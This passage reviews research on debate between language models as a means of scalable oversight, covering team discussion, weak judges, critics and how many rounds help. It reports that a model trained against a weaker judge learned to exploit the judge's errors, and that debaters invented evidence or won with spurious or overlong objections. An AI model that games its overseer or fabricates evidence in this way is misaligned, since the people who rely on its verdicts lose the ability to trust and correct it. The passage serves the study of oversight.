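Results were much more favourable on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. Teams of models, usually three, had to work out every character's role from the characters' statements. Each model first gave a complete solution, then the models discussed one character at a time and revised their answers.

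| Characters in the puzzle | Team fully correct, before and after | Average model fully correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% → 69% | 35% → 77% |
| 6 | 6% → 47% | 27% → 56% |
| 8 | 3% → 36% | 23% → 45% |

A supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke ties in the team's answer, which may have raised the team's final scores. The supervisor had no part in the individual models' answers, which also improved, by 22 to 42 points.

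Puzzles suit discussion because a solution is much easier to check than to find. If one model proposes a consistent set of roles, the others can test it against the statements, so its message is useful even though everyone has the same evidence. But Wu and colleagues did not compare the discussion with a single model working through the characters step by step for just as long. That comparison is important because, given Shu's result, reconsideration alone may account for part of the gain.

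Even here, models often stayed with a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash left one 34% of the time, and in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time. When the initial majority was right, every model finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Other things being equal, teams without a clear initial majority finished with higher accuracy, so some early disagreement seems to help. A second complete pass through the characters made no significant difference.

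The number of useful rounds depends on the task. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement and accuracy both rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. That is somewhat more rounds than Shu's panel needed. Models in these experiments converge after one to four rounds, but any gain in accuracy depends on whether they can check what the others tell them.

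### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Early experiments on judged debate mostly used questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no significant gain for human judges when people debated for one or two turns. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found clear gains with language models as debaters.

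A team at Google DeepMind, also led by Kenton, tested a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. Results were mixed on mathematics, code and logic, where the debaters and the judge saw the same problem.

Debate has an easy advantage when the judge has not read the story, because the judge starts near chance and almost any relevant passage helps. Part of the gain therefore comes from finding evidence rather than exposing a false argument. Such experiments are closer to Aaronson's setting than to debate theory, and they are less informative about a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

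People can gain from debate even when they already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems. After *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who were initially sceptical of mainstream views gained about as much from debate as the others.

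Model judges gain less reliably. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that, among model judges without added conditioning, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. It lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and of the open-source models. The suggested explanation is that Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, while the open-source models cannot assess the arguments well enough. If so, debate would work best with a judge weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker.

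### When a critic helps a judge who sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify when debate helps without hidden information. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem. A second copy, the critic, had no assigned side and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks.

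The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that counts correct and incorrect solutions equally even if one type is more common:

| Task | Debater, and share of problems it solves alone | Judge, and share of problems it solves alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
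| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 15.7 |

The gap in solving ability does not predict the gain. It is wider in the second row than in the first, but only the first pair benefited. The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at *recognising* a correct solution, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges often summarised the objection as an opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

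When the critic did help, it mainly kept the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The critic could point to an input on which the program failed or a puzzle square that did not fit. The judge could check such a flaw without solving the problem, much as the judge in a cross-examination checks a single gate.

Debate may be the wrong format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, settle their differences step by step. The procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. A weak judge may find it easier to follow a shared conclusion than to choose between skilled opponents. However, a false agreement would also be most dangerous with a weak judge, who is the least able to notice it.

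### Whether extra rounds help the judge

Most experiments have found little benefit from longer debates. The 2024 study from Google DeepMind reported no significant gain from additional turns. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compared two turns with four on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The number of turns made no significant difference to how much higher a debater scored when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges did as well with only the solution and the critic's first statement.

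One statement is enough if it identifies a flaw that the judge can check, and an error in a school mathematics problem can be described in a sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the theory predicts a benefit from more turns only on harder problems. None of these experiments is structured like the 100-round debate about counting primes, so we cannot infer from them how many rounds a judge would need on a problem too large for one critic to summarise.

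More rounds can also make the judge perform worse. Chen and colleagues assigned debaters opposite sides on whether a model's answer contained an error, and the judge did worse as they added rounds. When debaters were told to help the judge, results were about the same at every length. The opposing debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, so each round gave the judge more misleading text.

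The main evidence for an extra round comes from a training experiment. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the baseline, the judge read only a solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it earned a higher reward as critic when the judge rejected the solution.

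In the baseline, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain over the baseline is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

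When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster. With this weaker judge, adding a critique to the solution improved results, and adding the solver's rebuttal improved them further. Extra rounds may therefore matter more during training than in a single test, where the debaters have not yet learned to exploit the judge.

Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room for some explanations. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that solutions improved but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, on which the model and judge already did well before training.

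### Replies to the negative results

Chen and colleagues argue that poor protocols, rather than debate itself, cause many of the failures. Different models make different mistakes, so in the paper's tests, someone who always knew which of two models to trust could remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. In the paper's *collaborative* protocol, debaters supply missing evidence, concede correct points and quote passages that a program checks word for word.

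They scored each method with F2, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are right, weighting the first more heavily. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 on average over ten runs. It scored 83.5 with Llama 3.1-70B as a collaborative partner, but 62.1 when the two argued opposite sides. The collaborative version also beat repeated sampling from one model at the same cost. But a weak partner could remove the advantage. With Mistral-Small, the collaborative score was 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

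Other results suggest that judged debate could improve with better debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that truth had a larger advantage over falsehood when the debaters were more persuasive, as Khan and colleagues had found earlier. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model. The success rate still fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

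Almost all of these experiments used models much weaker than the frontier models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Choi and colleagues got their main results from small models released in 2024, and Chen and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Shu's panel combined newer models with old ones such as GPT-4o-mini. The trained debaters were from the Gemini 2.5 generation. The strongest debaters in Elasky and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also at least one generation old.

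The older results may understate how much discussion can improve accuracy, since stronger models broke from wrong majorities more often in the logic puzzles, and the pairs that gained from a critic in Elasky and colleagues' study were the most capable ones. But better models do not necessarily change their minds more often. The GPT-5.6 models in Qian's study, which are closest to the frontier, kept their answers almost every time on opinion questions where every member had the same information.
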